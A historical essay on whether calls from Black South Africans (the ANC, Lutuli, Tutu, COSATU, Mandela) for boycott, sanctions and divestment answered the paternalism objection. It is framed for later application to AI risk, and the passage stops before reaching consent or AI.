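# Calls for sanctions from the oppressed as the moral warrant for apartheid divestment, and who could make such a call about AI risk

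## Apartheid, divestment and the charge of paternalism

From the late 1950s until the early 1990s, opponents of apartheid urged people outside South Africa to stop buying from the country, lending to it and investing in it. Critics objected that outsiders were deciding for Black South Africans, who would lose jobs if foreign companies left, while the students, churches and city councils pressing for withdrawal in the United States and Britain would lose very little. Campaigners usually answered that South Africans had asked for this pressure. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had done so, as had Black trade unions and Desmond Tutu, the Anglican bishop who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1984. In this report, a call is a public appeal by members or organisations of an oppressed group for outsiders to put economic pressure on their oppressor. Whether a call gives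 outsiders a warrant, meaning an entitlement to do what would otherwise be open to moral complaint, depends on what the complaint was. Later campaigns have faced the same difficulty, which is greatest where the people in danger have no movement or union that could make a call, as with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

Apartheid, Afrikaans for "apartness", was the system of racial rule that the National Party built after it came to power in 1948. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, the state assigned every South African at birth to a racial group, which determined the person's political, civil and economic rights. The International Commission of Jurists' report *South Africa* (1988) put the number of Africans in 1985 at about 21.2 million, or 72 per cent of the population, and the number of whites at 4.6 million. Until 1983 only whites elected Parliament. The constitution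 of that year added chambers for Indians and for people of mixed descent, whom the state called "coloured", but none for Africans. The government held that Africans belonged politically to "homelands", territories it had marked out by language and culture. It declared four of them independent, but the rest of the world refused to recognise their independence.

In practice, the economy depended on Black workers. They made up about three quarters of the workforce and half of its skilled labour, according to *An Investment Strategy to Undermine Apartheid* (1985), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank that opposed withdrawal. Over 300 American companies had subsidiaries in South Africa, among them Ford, General Motors, IBM and Mobil. Their $2 billion in assets made up a fifth of all foreign direct investment, and they dominated the oil and computer industries.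 Foreign companies therefore paid wages to Black workers and also supplied fuel, machines and taxes to the state that denied those workers the vote. Losing a job could also mean losing the right to stay in town. If American firms closed, many of the Black workers they laid off could be deported to the homelands.

### Divestment, disinvestment and sanctions

In *Boycotts and Sanctions against South Africa*, the historian Simon Stevens (2016) treats all the economic measures as forms of boycott and sorts them by who boycotts.

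- Divestment is the act of a shareholder, such as a university or a pension fund, that sells its shares in companies doing business in or with South Africa.
- Disinvestment is the act of a company that closes or sells its own operations there.
- Sanctions are the act of a government that limits trade, lending or investment.

People at the time often blurred the first two. Stevens notes that in Britain "disinvestment" commonly covered both. *Apartheid Under Siege* (1985), an Africa News Service booklet for American readers, distinguished them in a separate box because some critics of apartheid favoured one and rejected the other. Governments could also force companies to do what they would not do voluntarily. In 1985 the main sanctions bill before the United States Congress would have banned new investment, loans and computer sales to the South African government, and imports of the Krugerrand,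 a gold coin, while leaving existing factories alone. A stronger bill from Representative Ronald Dellums would have ordered every American company out and stopped nearly all trade.

The distinction matters because some measures lead to job losses less directly than others. Suppose a New York pension fund sells its shares in Ford, which had a plant in Port Elizabeth, South Africa. Another investor buys them, and Ford still has the same money and the same plant. For the sale to affect jobs there, enough other investors must sell, or talk publicly about selling, to worry Ford's managers about the share price or the company's reputation. The managers must then decide that their South African business is worth less than the trouble it brings, and leave. Even then, people may not lose their jobs.

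Companies that left South Africa in late 1986 cut their ties to different degrees. Eastman Kodak, which had 460 employees there, announced that it would sell its assets, close its offices and stop shipping its products to the country, citing the worsening economy and the lack of progress in dismantling apartheid. The British bank Barclays sold out under pressure from anti-apartheid groups and for commercial reasons, but an official of the South African bank said that the two would continue to exchange facilities, information and staff. Kodak's workers therefore had more reason to fear for their jobs than Barclays' staff, who might have noticed little beyond the change of owner. The Heritage Foundation, citing *The Economist*, warned that American withdrawal would threaten the jobs of 120,000 Black workers. It also thought that the South African government or local firms would probably take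 over the abandoned businesses, in which case fewer than 120,000 jobs would have been lost.

The weak link between share sales and job losses gave campaigners only a limited defence. If a share sale is too remote to put anyone in Port Elizabeth out of work, it is probably also too remote to influence the government in Pretoria. A government may give way to the threat of withdrawal before any plant shuts, so divestment could work without job losses. But anyone who claimed that divestment would be effective had to accept that it might harm workers.

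### What the paternalism objection claims

A daughter decides that her father can no longer drive safely and, for his sake, sells his car without asking him. He now has to take the bus. This is paternalism, which means imposing a burden on someone for their own good without their agreement. If he had told her to sell the car, he would still have to take the bus, but he would have no grounds for complaint.

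Applied to South Africa, the objection is that outsiders who divest act for the good of Black workers without asking them, though the workers bear the losses. This case differs from the daughter's in two ways. She disposes of something that belongs to her father, whereas the pension fund sells its own shares and Ford would be closing its own plant. Her father also receives both the loss and the benefit, whereas an assembly worker who loses his wages may gain less from the end of apartheid than a teenager who never had wages to lose. In that case the outsider imposes a loss on one person for the sake of another, which may need more justification than paternalism does. The objection still applies despite these differences, because campaigners defended withdrawal by the good it would do Black South Africans, and anyone who gives that reason can fairly expect to be asked whether Black South Africans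 agreed.

Critics tended to run three complaints together, and each needs a different kind of answer.

One objection to sanctions was that they would hurt Black South Africans, a prediction that economic evidence can help assess. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state who designed the Reagan administration's policy of "constructive engagement" with Pretoria, told the Africa News Service that sanctions might end up hurting Blacks and the neighbouring states. Supporters of withdrawal replied that foreign investment went into machinery, often at the expense of labour. They added that the government had made its major changes under the international pressure of the 1980s, not in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the economy grew much faster. This timing suggests that pressure helped but does not establish it, because Black trade unions, which the government legalised in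 1979, were also growing in the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation credited the changes to the unions and to industrial growth.

The objection that Black South Africans did not want disinvestment is a claim about opinion, so surveys are relevant. The Heritage Foundation cited polls in which urban Black South Africans opposed disinvestment by about three to one. When Tutu appealed for sanctions in April 1986, he said that more than 70 per cent of Black South Africans supported some form of them. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because one is about disinvestment and the other is about sanctions of any form.

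The objection that outsiders have no standing to decide is a claim about authority, so no forecast or poll can settle it. Even an outsider who correctly guesses what people want has made a decision that belonged to them. This objection lay behind the charge by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, head of the KwaZulu homeland, that Americans wanted withdrawal for "purity of conscience".

Critics can object that divestment harms black South Africans, that they don't want it, or that outsiders have no standing to choose it for them. These are separate complaints. Striking workers lose pay and still want the strike, so showing that divestment harms people doesn't show that they oppose it. A call for sanctions from the oppressed also answers some of these complaints better than others. It doesn't save any jobs. It is some evidence that people want sanctions, though how strong depends on the caller's following.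 It best answers the complaint about standing, but only if the caller was entitled to speak for the people who would bear the harm.

### Why outsiders could not simply ask

Outsiders could not judge from elections whether Africans in South Africa accepted a policy, because Africans had no vote for Parliament. The government also outlawed the ANC in 1960. Under a 1963 law, the police could detain people for up to 90 days without visitors if they suspected them of breaking the Unlawful Organizations Act of 1960, and could then arrest them again, according to South African History Online. A 1965 law extended the period to 180 days.

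Speaking in favour of economic pressure was risky. For most of the period, the risk came from security laws so broad that nobody could be sure what they covered. The Terrorism Act of 1967 reached speech and writing as well as physical acts. *New S.A. Bill* (1967), a news agency report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that the bill set a minimum sentence of five years in jail and a maximum of death, and allowed suspects to be detained indefinitely. The American magazine Southern Africa (1978) reported that many Black South Africans had risked prosecution under such laws to protest against foreign investment.

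The Internal Security Act of 1982 came closer to prohibiting calls for divestment. As the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* summarizes it, Section 54(2) prohibited causing "prejudice or interruption" to an industry with the purpose of bringing about political or economic change. A speech asking Ford to leave would closely fit that wording. Under other sections, the authorities could act without a conviction. They could ban a person from attending meetings and forbid anyone to quote him, or hold him indefinitely in solitary confinement for interrogation, and no court could review the detention order. Still, when Tutu called for sanctions in April 1986, lawyers disagreed about whether such an appeal was illegal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tutu Risks Treason Charge in Urging S. Africa Sanctions*.

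The government removed the doubt two months later, on 12 June 1986, when it declared a countrywide state of emergency under the Public Safety Act of 1953. The emergency regulations made it an offence to utter, write or possess a "subversive statement", and the definition expressly included encouraging disinvestment or sanctions. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison or a fine of 20,000 rand. In July, after a metalworkers' union applied to it, the Natal Supreme Court struck down five of the six definitions as too vague. It left only the one that dealt with strikes, boycotts, civil disobedience and resistance to conscription. On that reading, calls for sanctions were lawful again. Yet in August the Los Angeles Times (1986) still described them as illegal, and reported that Tutu had not repeated his inside the country since the emergency began, though he still made them abroad. The newspaper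 may have missed the ruling, and a cautious speaker would probably not have wanted to test it.

In December the government rewrote the regulations to close the gaps the courts had found, and extended "boycott actions" to cover boycotts of particular firms and products. Subversive statements "orally or in writing" now carried a penalty of ten years in prison, with or without the option of the fine. The Mail & Guardian, in *The Emergency made Simple* (1986), pointed out that this could cover remarks at the dinner table, and printed the telephone numbers of cabinet ministers so that readers could ring for permission.

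The authorities did not enforce all this evenly. In March 1985 the South African ambassador in Washington, Brand Fourie, dismissed the claim that Tutu would go to jail for talking about disinvestment, saying that Americans could hear Tutu's views on their own televisions. That was a fair reply about Tutu, whose Nobel prize gave him some protection, but a poor one about someone like a shop steward in Port Elizabeth. The lawyers of the International Commission of Jurists withheld the names of many people they interviewed, because those people had talked to them at personal risk.

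These laws also skewed the public debate. A Black businessman could attack sanctions in any newspaper, while one who supported them risked prison. Silence therefore showed neither opposition nor support. An outsider who wanted the workers' agreement had to rely on exiled leaders, churches, the new unions and opinion polls as substitutes, and critics could challenge each of these as unrepresentative or unfree.

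### The Sullivan Principles

The Sullivan Principles seemed to make it unnecessary to ask Black South Africans what they wanted. Leon Sullivan, a Black American minister who sat on the board of General Motors, drew up this voluntary code of conduct for American companies in South Africa in the late 1970s. Firms that signed it promised to desegregate their workplaces, remove racial distinctions from their pay scales, and train and promote more Black staff. According to Heritage Foundation figures, companies following the code employed about 70 per cent of all workers in American firms there by 1985. The paternalism objection had little force against the code because workers kept their jobs and the companies bore the expense.

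The code also suited American opinion. In a *Business Week*/Harris poll of February 1985, reported by the Africa News Service, 70 per cent wanted American companies to push for change in South Africa, and only 18 per cent wanted to force them all to close their operations there, though more than half thought withdrawal would be at least somewhat effective. Several Republican bills in Congress would have penalised firms that ignored the code. The Heritage Foundation wanted a modified version of it alongside more American investment, arguing that economic growth was already weakening apartheid.

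Even perfect compliance with the Sullivan code would have helped only the 120,000 or so Black workers on American payrolls, in a country of 21 million Africans, and integrated canteens did not give those workers the vote. Franklin Williams, president of the Phelps-Stokes Fund, an American foundation, complained that no American company had challenged the system at its base by hiring Africans who sought work outside the areas the state prescribed for them. Companies, by contrast, complained that the ratings of their compliance were subjective, and some objected when Sullivan proposed revisions that would have required them to take political action against apartheid laws.

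The complaint about standing partly applied to the code too, since Americans had decided on behalf of Black South Africans that companies should stay, much as others proposed to decide that they should leave. Staying put no new burden on the workers, so few people thought to ask who had authorised it. In June 1987 Sullivan himself gave up on the code, acknowledging that it had been ineffective. He urged the American companies to leave South Africa (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

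## The appeals for boycott and sanctions from inside South Africa, 1958 to 1993

By the time Leon Sullivan told American companies to leave South Africa in 1987, opponents of apartheid there had been asking outsiders for economic pressure for almost thirty years. In 1959 they wanted British shoppers to avoid South African goods for a month, but in 1987 they wanted governments to cut off nearly all dealings with the country. Some of them answered to members who paid subscriptions and could vote them out. Others, such as Tutu, were informal representatives, who spoke for a group that had not elected them.

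### Accra, December 1958

An international trade boycott of South Africa first won wide support at the All-African People's Conference in Accra, in newly independent Ghana. Political parties, trade unions and other non-governmental groups from across the continent attended. The delegates wanted the independent African states that traded with South Africa to impose economic sanctions in protest at its racial discrimination. They also wanted African countries to stop sending it migrant workers and to have no diplomatic relations with it.

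The ANC sent a delegation, and one of its members, the writer Ezekiel Mphahlele, convened the committee that produced the resolution. By October 1960 the South African Communist Party was crediting the ANC with the idea, the earliest such claim Stevens found. Stevens traces the proposal to Michael Scott, a British clergyman who had been urging sanctions for years, chiefly over South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled. Scott came to Accra because Hosea Kutako, a Herero chief from the territory, asked him to represent the Herero. He circulated a statement by Mburumba Kerina, a South West African student, who proposed that the independent states cut commercial ties until South Africa placed the territory under United Nations trusteeship. Mphahlele's committee kept the sanctions but aimed them at apartheid as a whole. It met in private, so nobody knows how much the South Africans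 in the room contributed to the change.

The resolution was therefore an appeal from African nationalists in general. It gained South African backing a few days later, when the ANC approved it at its annual conference in Durban. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's prime minister and the host in Accra, did not support it. He said that a boycott was "the same as total war" and announced that he hoped to exchange ambassadors with Pretoria. No independent African state imposed sanctions in 1959.

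That year the ANC was focused on preparing a boycott inside South Africa of goods from firms with ties to the National Party. In May 1959 it added potatoes, because farmers grew them with the forced labour of Africans convicted of minor offences, such as breaking the pass laws that controlled where they could live and work. A boycott suited the leadership because the police could not arrest people for refusing to buy goods. The boycott's main purpose was to build support for the ANC among Black South Africans, and Stevens argues that an international boycott was largely irrelevant to that goal.

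### The appeal of December 1959

The British boycott began on 26 June 1959, the day the ANC had chosen to start its own. The organiser was the Committee of African Organisations, which brought together groups of Africans in Britain, most of them students. According to AAM Archives' *Boycott*, a collection of documents from what became the Anti-Apartheid Movement, the speakers at the launch in London included Scott, the Tanganyikan leader Julius Nyerere and Tennyson Makiwane of the ANC.

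By September the campaign had almost died. Patrick van Rensburg, a former South African diplomat and a member of the country's multiracial Liberal Party, set about reviving it. He proposed an intense one-month boycott in March 1960, which respectable organisations would find easier to support than an indefinite boycott. On 4 November he wrote to Albert Lutuli (also spelled Luthuli), the president of the ANC, to ask for "a statement calling freshly and clearly for the boycott".

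Lutuli agreed, and two others signed with him: Monty Naicker, the president of the South African Indian Congress, and Peter Brown, the national chairman of the Liberal Party, who wrote the draft. In *Joint Statement by Chief Albert Lutuli, Dr. G.M. Naicker and Peter Brown*, Lutuli, Naicker and Brown (1959) asked the people of Britain to support a one-month "limited boycott". They turned to Britain because its Parliament had approved the act that created the Union of South Africa. They explained that petitions and deputations had failed, that strikes were illegal, and that non-white South Africans had too little buying power to move the government by themselves. They attached no conditions, but listed what the boycott was protesting, including the loss of political rights, the colour bar in industry, passes for African women and low wages.

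They conceded that non-white people might well be the first to suffer from boycotts, but said that every organisation "which commands any important Non-White support" in South Africa favoured external boycotts. They also said that discrimination would continue without such measures.

This was roughly true of the large political movements. The leaders of the ANC and the Indian Congress were signing it, and leaders of the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), which had recently split from the ANC, also spoke publicly for an international boycott at around that time. They could all do so legally because advocating a boycott became an offence only in March 1960. But some members may have doubted what their leaders favoured, and the people most exposed to a fruit boycott were farm workers, many of whom probably belonged to no organisation.

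The signatories also differed in their claim to speak for the oppressed. Lutuli led the main African movement. Brown was white, as were most of his party's leaders, and he had party reasons for backing the boycott. He hoped it would win Africans over to the Liberals before they turned to what he called "extreme nationalism", and that it would offer an alternative to violence. But he did consult African members of the party, and he told doubters that every one with whom he had discussed the boycott supported it.

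The appeal asked workers to risk very little. The British Labour Party, whose backing made the campaign a national issue, wanted only a gesture. David Ennals, its international secretary, calculated that even if every British shopper took part, the month's boycott would reduce sales of South African goods by £2 million, and he said he was determined not to hit the South African economy hard. Agreement to such a boycott is hard to read as agreement to the closure of car plants a generation later. Yet according to AAM Archives, the Anti-Apartheid Movement based its boycott campaigns on this appeal for the next 35 years. The British campaigners kept closely to the wording when they first printed it. Their version, *A Direct Appeal From South Africa* (Luthuli, Naicker and Brown, 1960), proposes the boycott for "this year" instead of "next year", with a starting date of 1 March.

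### Whether the ANC asked first

Almost all the British campaigners later remembered their boycott as a response to a call from Lutuli. Christabel Gurney, a researcher who was also an anti-apartheid activist, gives a similar account in *When the Boycott Began to Bite* (1999). She writes that the ANC asked the Committee of African Organisations in the spring of 1959 to organise a boycott, and sent Makiwane overseas to promote it. She quotes an ANC statement from those months that called local purchasing power, combined with that of sympathetic organisations overseas, "a devastating weapon".

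Stevens, who worked through the papers of the ANC, the British campaign and several governments, disagrees on both points. He finds no evidence that Lutuli or the ANC called for an international boycott before December 1959, and regards the "devastating weapon" line as at most an indirect reference to one. In his account, the idea reached London through a newspaper. On 23 April 1959 Ronald Segal, a magazine editor close to the ANC, urged students in Cape Town to boycott Nationalist products and read to them from a leaked business memorandum whose writers worried that boycotts might spread overseas. The next day the British weekly *Tribune* ran the headline "Boycott South African Goods!" Rosalynde Ainslie, who represented Segal's magazine in London, put the idea to her fellow South African exiles, but only Vella Pillay showed much enthusiasm. She then took it to the Committee of African Organisations,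 which adopted it eagerly and set up a boycott committee of eight members, two of them South African.

In March 1959 a newspaper aligned with the ANC reported that Makiwane had left the country to attend a youth conference in Cairo, and it mentioned no mission. He wrote often about the boycott over the following year but never claimed a mandate for it. An ANC member alleged in 1975 that Makiwane had left without permission, but the ANC expelled him that year, so the allegation is weak evidence.

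The campaigners' own minutes are stronger evidence. At a meeting on 16 December 1959, van Rensburg remarked that the campaign had arisen out of a request from South Africa. Other members corrected him, saying that it was a British campaign and that the ANC "had not yet made any direct call". Lutuli and the others had dated their appeal 5 December, but the campaign did not release it to the press until 21 December. Those present would have found an earlier call extremely useful, so their denial is good evidence that there had not been one. Van Rensburg, who had asked Lutuli to call "freshly", apparently believed there had, so the matter was already confused.

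Stevens also records evidence that points the other way. In February 1959 the secretariat in Accra printed an appeal from an anonymous ANC representative urging Africans to refuse South African oranges. Stevens cannot tell whether the ANC's leaders had approved it, and found no sign that the organisers of boycotts abroad had read it. In September Nyerere told a conference in Tanganyika that an unnamed person in South Africa had written to ask that African countries boycott certain goods. A month later Mary Louise Hooper, an American who had worked for Lutuli, told campaigners in New York that the ANC's leaders had suggested nothing definite but were "anxious to have the boycott spread".

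Hooper knew the people concerned, and her report fits nearly all of the evidence. The ANC's leaders wanted a boycott abroad but had not yet asked for one. On the narrower question of whether the ANC sent instructions, Stevens has the stronger case. Gurney's short article cites no document for the request. Several scholars date the call to an ANC conference in April 1959, but no such conference took place, and Stevens thinks their account probably derives indirectly from Segal's speech. Someone may still have passed a request to London by word of mouth.

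If Stevens is right, the British campaigners began on their own judgement and obtained the call six months later. Ennals, by then vice-chairman of the campaign, wrote in December 1959 that the "image" for the British public should be of a response to a request from South Africa. The sentence disappeared from later drafts of his memorandum. A request helped the campaigners answer two common criticisms, that Black South Africans would be the first to suffer and that anyone who boycotted South Africa ought in consistency to boycott every country with an objectionable government. To the second, they could now reply that South Africans had asked for the boycott.

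A call that someone has solicited can still be sincere, and it counts as long as the person asked was free to refuse. Nothing suggests that Lutuli was not free to refuse van Rensburg, and his organisation had already approved the Accra resolution. But his call could not authorise campaigning that had begun before he was asked. Between June and December 1959 the campaigners could say they believed South Africans would welcome the boycott, but they couldn't truthfully say they were acting on a request.

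A call is also weaker evidence of what people want if campaigners solicited it. The ANC could lawfully have appealed to Britain at any time that year, but it put its effort into the potato boycott. Campaigners choose whom to ask, too. Van Rensburg approached leaders who were likely to agree, and if one had declined, British shoppers would probably never have heard about it.

The wishes of South Africans played an even smaller part in spreading the boycott beyond Britain. In December 1959 the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), the non-communist world labour federation, told its member unions to organise boycotts of South African goods. At an earlier meeting the British delegate had warned of "further misery" for the poor in South Africa. Jacobus Oldenbroek, the general secretary, replied in October that he could think of a hundred reasons against a boycott and one in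 favour, that the ICFTU's friends in Africa wanted it. He meant chiefly the Kenyan unions under Tom Mboya. The ICFTU was on bad terms with South Africa's ANC-allied union federation. Even in Kenya, some of Mboya's colleagues had protested that workers in South Africa would suffer if transport workers refused to handle the goods.

### Lutuli and King, 1962

On 21 March 1960, police at Sharpeville shot dead 69 people protesting against the pass laws, and the government banned the ANC and the PAC soon afterwards. Lutuli's next appeal, made jointly with the American civil rights leader Martin Luther King, went much further than a month of boycott. In *Joint statement by Chief Albert J. Lutuli and the Reverend Dr. Martin*, Lutuli and King (1962) called for an "international quarantine" of apartheid. They asked readers to press their governments for economic sanctions, to write to their countries'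 missions at the United Nations, to stop buying South African products, and not to trade or invest in the country. They saw two possible outcomes, a racial war or a transition to equality, and thought the government would accept the transition only under pressure from both inside and outside South Africa.

Of these appeals, the request not to invest comes closest to a call for divestment. It plainly applies to a pension fund considering buying shares in a company with a South African plant, but it is open to interpretation whether it also applies to selling shares that a fund already owns. The later callers spoke of disinvestment and sanctions, not of selling shares. A university that cited the appeals when it sold its shares in the 1980s was therefore relying on an inference, though a reasonable one, since selling was one of the few ways a university could press a company to leave South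 Africa.

Lutuli was still president of the ANC and had since received the Nobel Peace Prize, but the ANC could no longer lawfully hold a conference in South Africa to endorse or correct him. King and the prominent Americans who added their signatures had no South African following and were part of the public the appeal was meant to reach. For the next two decades, with both movements illegal at home, exiles made most of the appeals.

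### The unions and Tutu, 1984 to 1986

Unlike the exiles, the Black trade unions, legal since 1979, had members inside South Africa who might lose their jobs. *Sanctions and Disinvestment* (Reed, 1986) quotes the position that the Federation of South African Trade Unions (FOSATU) took in June 1984. FOSATU was concerned for its members' jobs and livelihoods, but it "fully" supported international pressure. In its considered view, the pressure for disinvestment had produced "a positive effect" and should not be reduced.

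FOSATU endorsed the pressure on companies to leave but did not ask them to go. A company under that pressure may raise wages, recognise a union or lobby Pretoria, and its workers gain from the threat as long as the company stays. Reed, writing in the left-wing journal *Inqaba*, thought this position ambiguous and wanted workers to put no trust in foreign companies or governments. Reed wanted them to rely instead on sanctions imposed by workers abroad, such as the shop workers at Dunnes in Ireland who had refused for seventeen months to handle South African goods.

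Tutu, too, began by threatening to call for sanctions. He visited West Germany in January 1985, shortly before he left the South African Council of Churches to become Bishop of Johannesburg. According to a magazine report, *Tutu will call for sanctions, unless*, he said that firms should house Black workers with their families and that there should be free trade unions. He also urged Western governments to insist that Pretoria stop forced removals, abolish banning orders, and either release detainees or bring them to court. If nothing had come of this in 18 to 24 months, he would call for "punitive economic sanctions". The Dutch foreign ministry gave a somewhat different account of what he had told its minister, in which foreign governments should gradually increase other pressure for two years and impose sanctions only if South Africans had found no peaceful solution by then. Employers could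 meet part of the condition in the magazine's account by treating their workers better, whereas the condition in the Dutch account was a political settlement.

On 2 April 1986, about fifteen months after he had set the deadline and before it had passed, Tutu called on foreign governments to impose punitive sanctions. He held church office and a Nobel prize and claimed majority support, but no assembly of South Africans had voted on his appeal.

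The Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), which FOSATU's unions helped to found, had held such a vote four months earlier. *COSATU Launch*, a report published in January 1986, says that 870 delegates represented 33 unions with 449,679 paid-up members at the founding congress in Durban. Under the new constitution, each union would send one delegate to a national congress for every 500 members, and most of each delegation had to be workers. The delegates resolved to support international pressure, "including disinvestment or the threat of disinvestment", as essential and effective, and said it would have to increase if the government remained intransigent. They also resolved that the country's "social wealth" must remain the property of its people, which presumably meant that departing companies should not take it with them.

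Elijah Barayi, the mineworkers' official they elected president, was blunter, telling a rally of 10,000 union members that the federation was "fully in favor of disinvestment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black Labor Federation in South Africa ‘Fully in Favor’ of Divestiture*. He said foreign companies should press the government to end apartheid and withdraw if it refused. In an interview afterwards he argued that Black people would suffer no more than they already did, much as the Black Consciousness leader Steve Biko had argued in the 1970s. The newspaper reported that few Black leaders had been willing to go so far in public, because of the security laws and the thousands of jobs at stake.

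Of all the callers in the series, COSATU had the clearest mandate from people who stood to lose their jobs, but that mandate covered only part of the Black population. Cyril Ramaphosa, who opened the congress, told the delegates that organised workers "are not representative of the working class as a whole", though he considered them its most effective weapon. Reed put the number of unemployed at three million or more, several times COSATU's membership. The Weekly Mail (1985) reported that COSATU was also starting without 20 Black unions that leaned towards Black Consciousness, the movement that wanted Black South Africans to organise independently of whites.

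### COSATU's complaints in 1987

Over the next year and a half, outsiders did much of what the callers had asked. In October 1986 the United States Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned imports of South African coal, steel, textiles and farm products, among other things. Many American companies sold their South African businesses. COSATU's delegates were unhappy with the results when they met for their second national congress in July 1987. Their resolutions, published that November (COSATU, 1987), are the most detailed account any of the callers gave of how outsiders should and should not act on a call.

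The delegates objected first to selective sanctions, meaning bans on particular products or dealings. They thought the packages then in force would not be effective against either business or the state, and that they caused "serious regional unemployment". A ban on coal, for instance, puts miners out of work but leaves the rest of the economy, and the government's revenue from it, largely unaffected. The delegates also complained that selective sanctions often served the interests of the countries imposing them. Reed had described something similar in textiles, where some foreign retailers had stopped placing orders in South Africa because of protectionist pressure at home, which had become linked with the calls for a boycott.

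The delegates called instead for comprehensive and mandatory sanctions, binding on all countries, as the only kind likely to put effective pressure on Pretoria. These would surely have eliminated more jobs in total than the selective bans did, so the delegates cannot have been objecting to job losses as such. Union members may similarly agree to lose a month's pay in a strike that could succeed but refuse to lose a day's pay for a token stoppage. COSATU was offering conditional support for economic pressure, and one of its conditions was that the pressure be strong enough to work. A government that introduced another selective ban after July 1987 could hardly cite COSATU in its defence.

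The delegates also wanted an end to loans and credit for the South African state and for business, to the recruitment of skilled workers overseas, and to sporting tours in either direction. They asked other countries to refuse South African tourists, businessmen and officials, to deny landing rights to South African Airways, to enforce the arms embargo, and to stop South Africans from emigrating or investing abroad. A loan ban can lead to job losses, since firms that cannot borrow may cut back. Most of the other measures would have inconvenienced white South Africans and the state well before they affected factory workers.

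The delegates said that disinvestment, as multinationals were practising it, was "nothing more than corporate camouflage" and often allowed the companies to increase their support for the government. A parent company could sell its subsidiary to a local buyer and keep close ties with it, as Barclays planned to do. Reed had observed a year earlier that most disinvestment consisted of selling shares, generally to South African companies, while the plant stayed where it was. Workers might then have a new employer with no American shareholders to worry about. The delegates did not ask companies to stay, but they also did not repeat the founding congress's explicit endorsement of disinvestment. They undertook to support "effective pressure" and demanded that any company planning to leave give COSATU notice, so that the two sides could negotiate in good faith.

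They also recorded that the organised working class in South Africa "have not had control of sanctions campaigns". This is close to the paternalism objection, but it came from people who had asked for sanctions. Legislators in Washington had chosen which goods to ban, and company boards had decided when and how to leave South Africa. The unions had called for pressure in 1985, but they had not meant to let outsiders decide everything else. The delegates also expected the government and its foreign backers to try to shift the burden of sanctions onto workers.

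The COSATU delegates also resolved to educate their own members about the sanctions resolution and the possible effects of its measures. This suggests that many members had not yet considered how comprehensive sanctions might harm them.

### Mandela's requests, 1990 and 1993

The government lifted its ban on the ANC on 2 February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela nine days later, after 27 years in prison. In his first speech, in Cape Town that evening, he asked foreign governments not to lift sanctions. Black South Africans still could not vote, and he thought that lifting sanctions might halt the process of ending apartheid. He repeated the request abroad that summer, including before the United States Congress.

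Mandela, by then the ANC's elected president, reversed the call for economic sanctions on 24 September 1993, when he told the United Nations Special Committee against Apartheid that the time had come to end them. The day before, the South African Parliament had agreed to set up a Transitional Executive Council, in which the ANC and other parties would help oversee the government until the first election open to all races. The Security Council kept its arms embargo until after that election, in April 1994.

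President George H. W. Bush lifted most federal American sanctions in July 1991, while the ANC was still asking governments to keep them. But many American states and cities kept their own restrictions until Mandela's speech.

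## The view that the appeals authorised outsiders to divest

Many campaigners thought outsiders were entitled to cut economic ties with South Africa, even if this did some harm to Black workers, because Black South Africans had asked them to. Some thought the request obliged outsiders to do so. The American states and cities that kept their restrictions until Mandela's speech of September 1993 similarly acted as though the decision to end them was his.

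### Willingness to suffer

In the spring of 1986 Ronald Dellums wrote to other members of Congress seeking sponsors for his bill to order every American company out of South Africa. He knew they would worry about jobs, so he cited an estimate that American investments employed fewer than 1 per cent of South African workers. But Dellums (1986) wrote that the best argument had come from Steve Biko, who died in police custody in 1977. In the quotation, for which Dellums gave no source, Biko acknowledged the argument that many Black people would lose their jobs, replied that foreign investment supported an unjust system, and added, "We blacks are perfectly willing to suffer the consequences."

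Tutu made the same case to about 2,500 people at the University of California, San Diego, in January 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tutu Likens Campus Rallies to Vietnam Era*. He scoffed at the idea that Black workers would be the first to suffer from sanctions. "We are suffering now," he said, and if more suffering would end the system, Black people had said clearly they would accept it. The audience chanted "UC divest" because the university had $2.4 billion of pension money in companies with South African ties.

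Others repeated the argument until the end of the decade. In August 1988, a Black South African Christian writing in the Los Angeles Times urged the Senate to pass comprehensive sanctions (*Sanctions Are the Price of Freedom*, 1988). The writer conceded that they would increase unemployment, but called this one of the "prices that we are willing to pay for our freedom". In January 1990, the clergyman and prominent apartheid opponent Allan Boesak told a Californian college audience that Black South Africans would rather suffer the possible consequences of divestiture than go on living under apartheid (*Boesak Speaks at Chapman, Urges Divestment*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

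These speakers combined two arguments. Tutu compared sanctions with life under apartheid when he said that Black people were already suffering, and he reported their consent when he said that they would accept more suffering.

The comparison is an effective reply to critics who had shown no interest in Black welfare until someone proposed sanctions. The writer of 1988 asked where the business community's concern had been when the law kept workers' wives and children out of the towns. Tutu told Western governments in April 1986 that they "should stop being so hypocritical", the Los Angeles Times reported. But these critics could still be right that sanctions would cost jobs, and people who are already suffering may be less able to bear a further loss. Luthuli and colleagues told British readers in 1960 that over half of African families in the towns lived below the breadline, and such a family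 cannot easily do without a wage. The argument therefore depends on Black South Africans' willingness to bear the loss.

British campaigners had relied on this view from the beginning. According to AAM Archives, the Boycott Movement answered the jobs argument by publicising the appeal from Lutuli and his co-signatories. In February 1960 the movement's sponsors, including the philosopher A. J. Ayer and the Labour politician Michael Foot, asked readers of the Spectator for donations. Altrincham, Ayer and colleagues (1960) wrote that the people of South Africa had almost no forms of peaceful protest left, and added, "They have asked for our help: we must now respond."

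When President Reagan vetoed the sanctions bill in September 1986, Tutu, speaking "as a victim of apartheid", said that Reagan did not think him as human as a white person. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tutu Calls Sanctions Moral Issue, Chides Reagan for Veto*, he would have told the president to decide whether he sided with the oppressed or the oppressor. Tutu's reply did not mention jobs. He treated the veto as a choice of sides, whereas Reagan's officials had treated sanctions as a question of what would promote change.

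### Three things a call can do

Suppose the tenants of a block of flats are on rent strike and ask the building's maintenance firm to stop work. They accept that the lift may break down. They tell the firm that the landlord gave way the last time repairs stopped. They also want the firm to stop on Monday and start again when they say so.

The tenants have given the firm consent to losing the lift, testimony about the landlord, and direction about what to do and when. They could have given any one of these without the others. A call for sanctions can likewise serve as consent, testimony or direction, and campaigners seldom said which they were relying on.

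### Consent

The argument from consent runs as follows.

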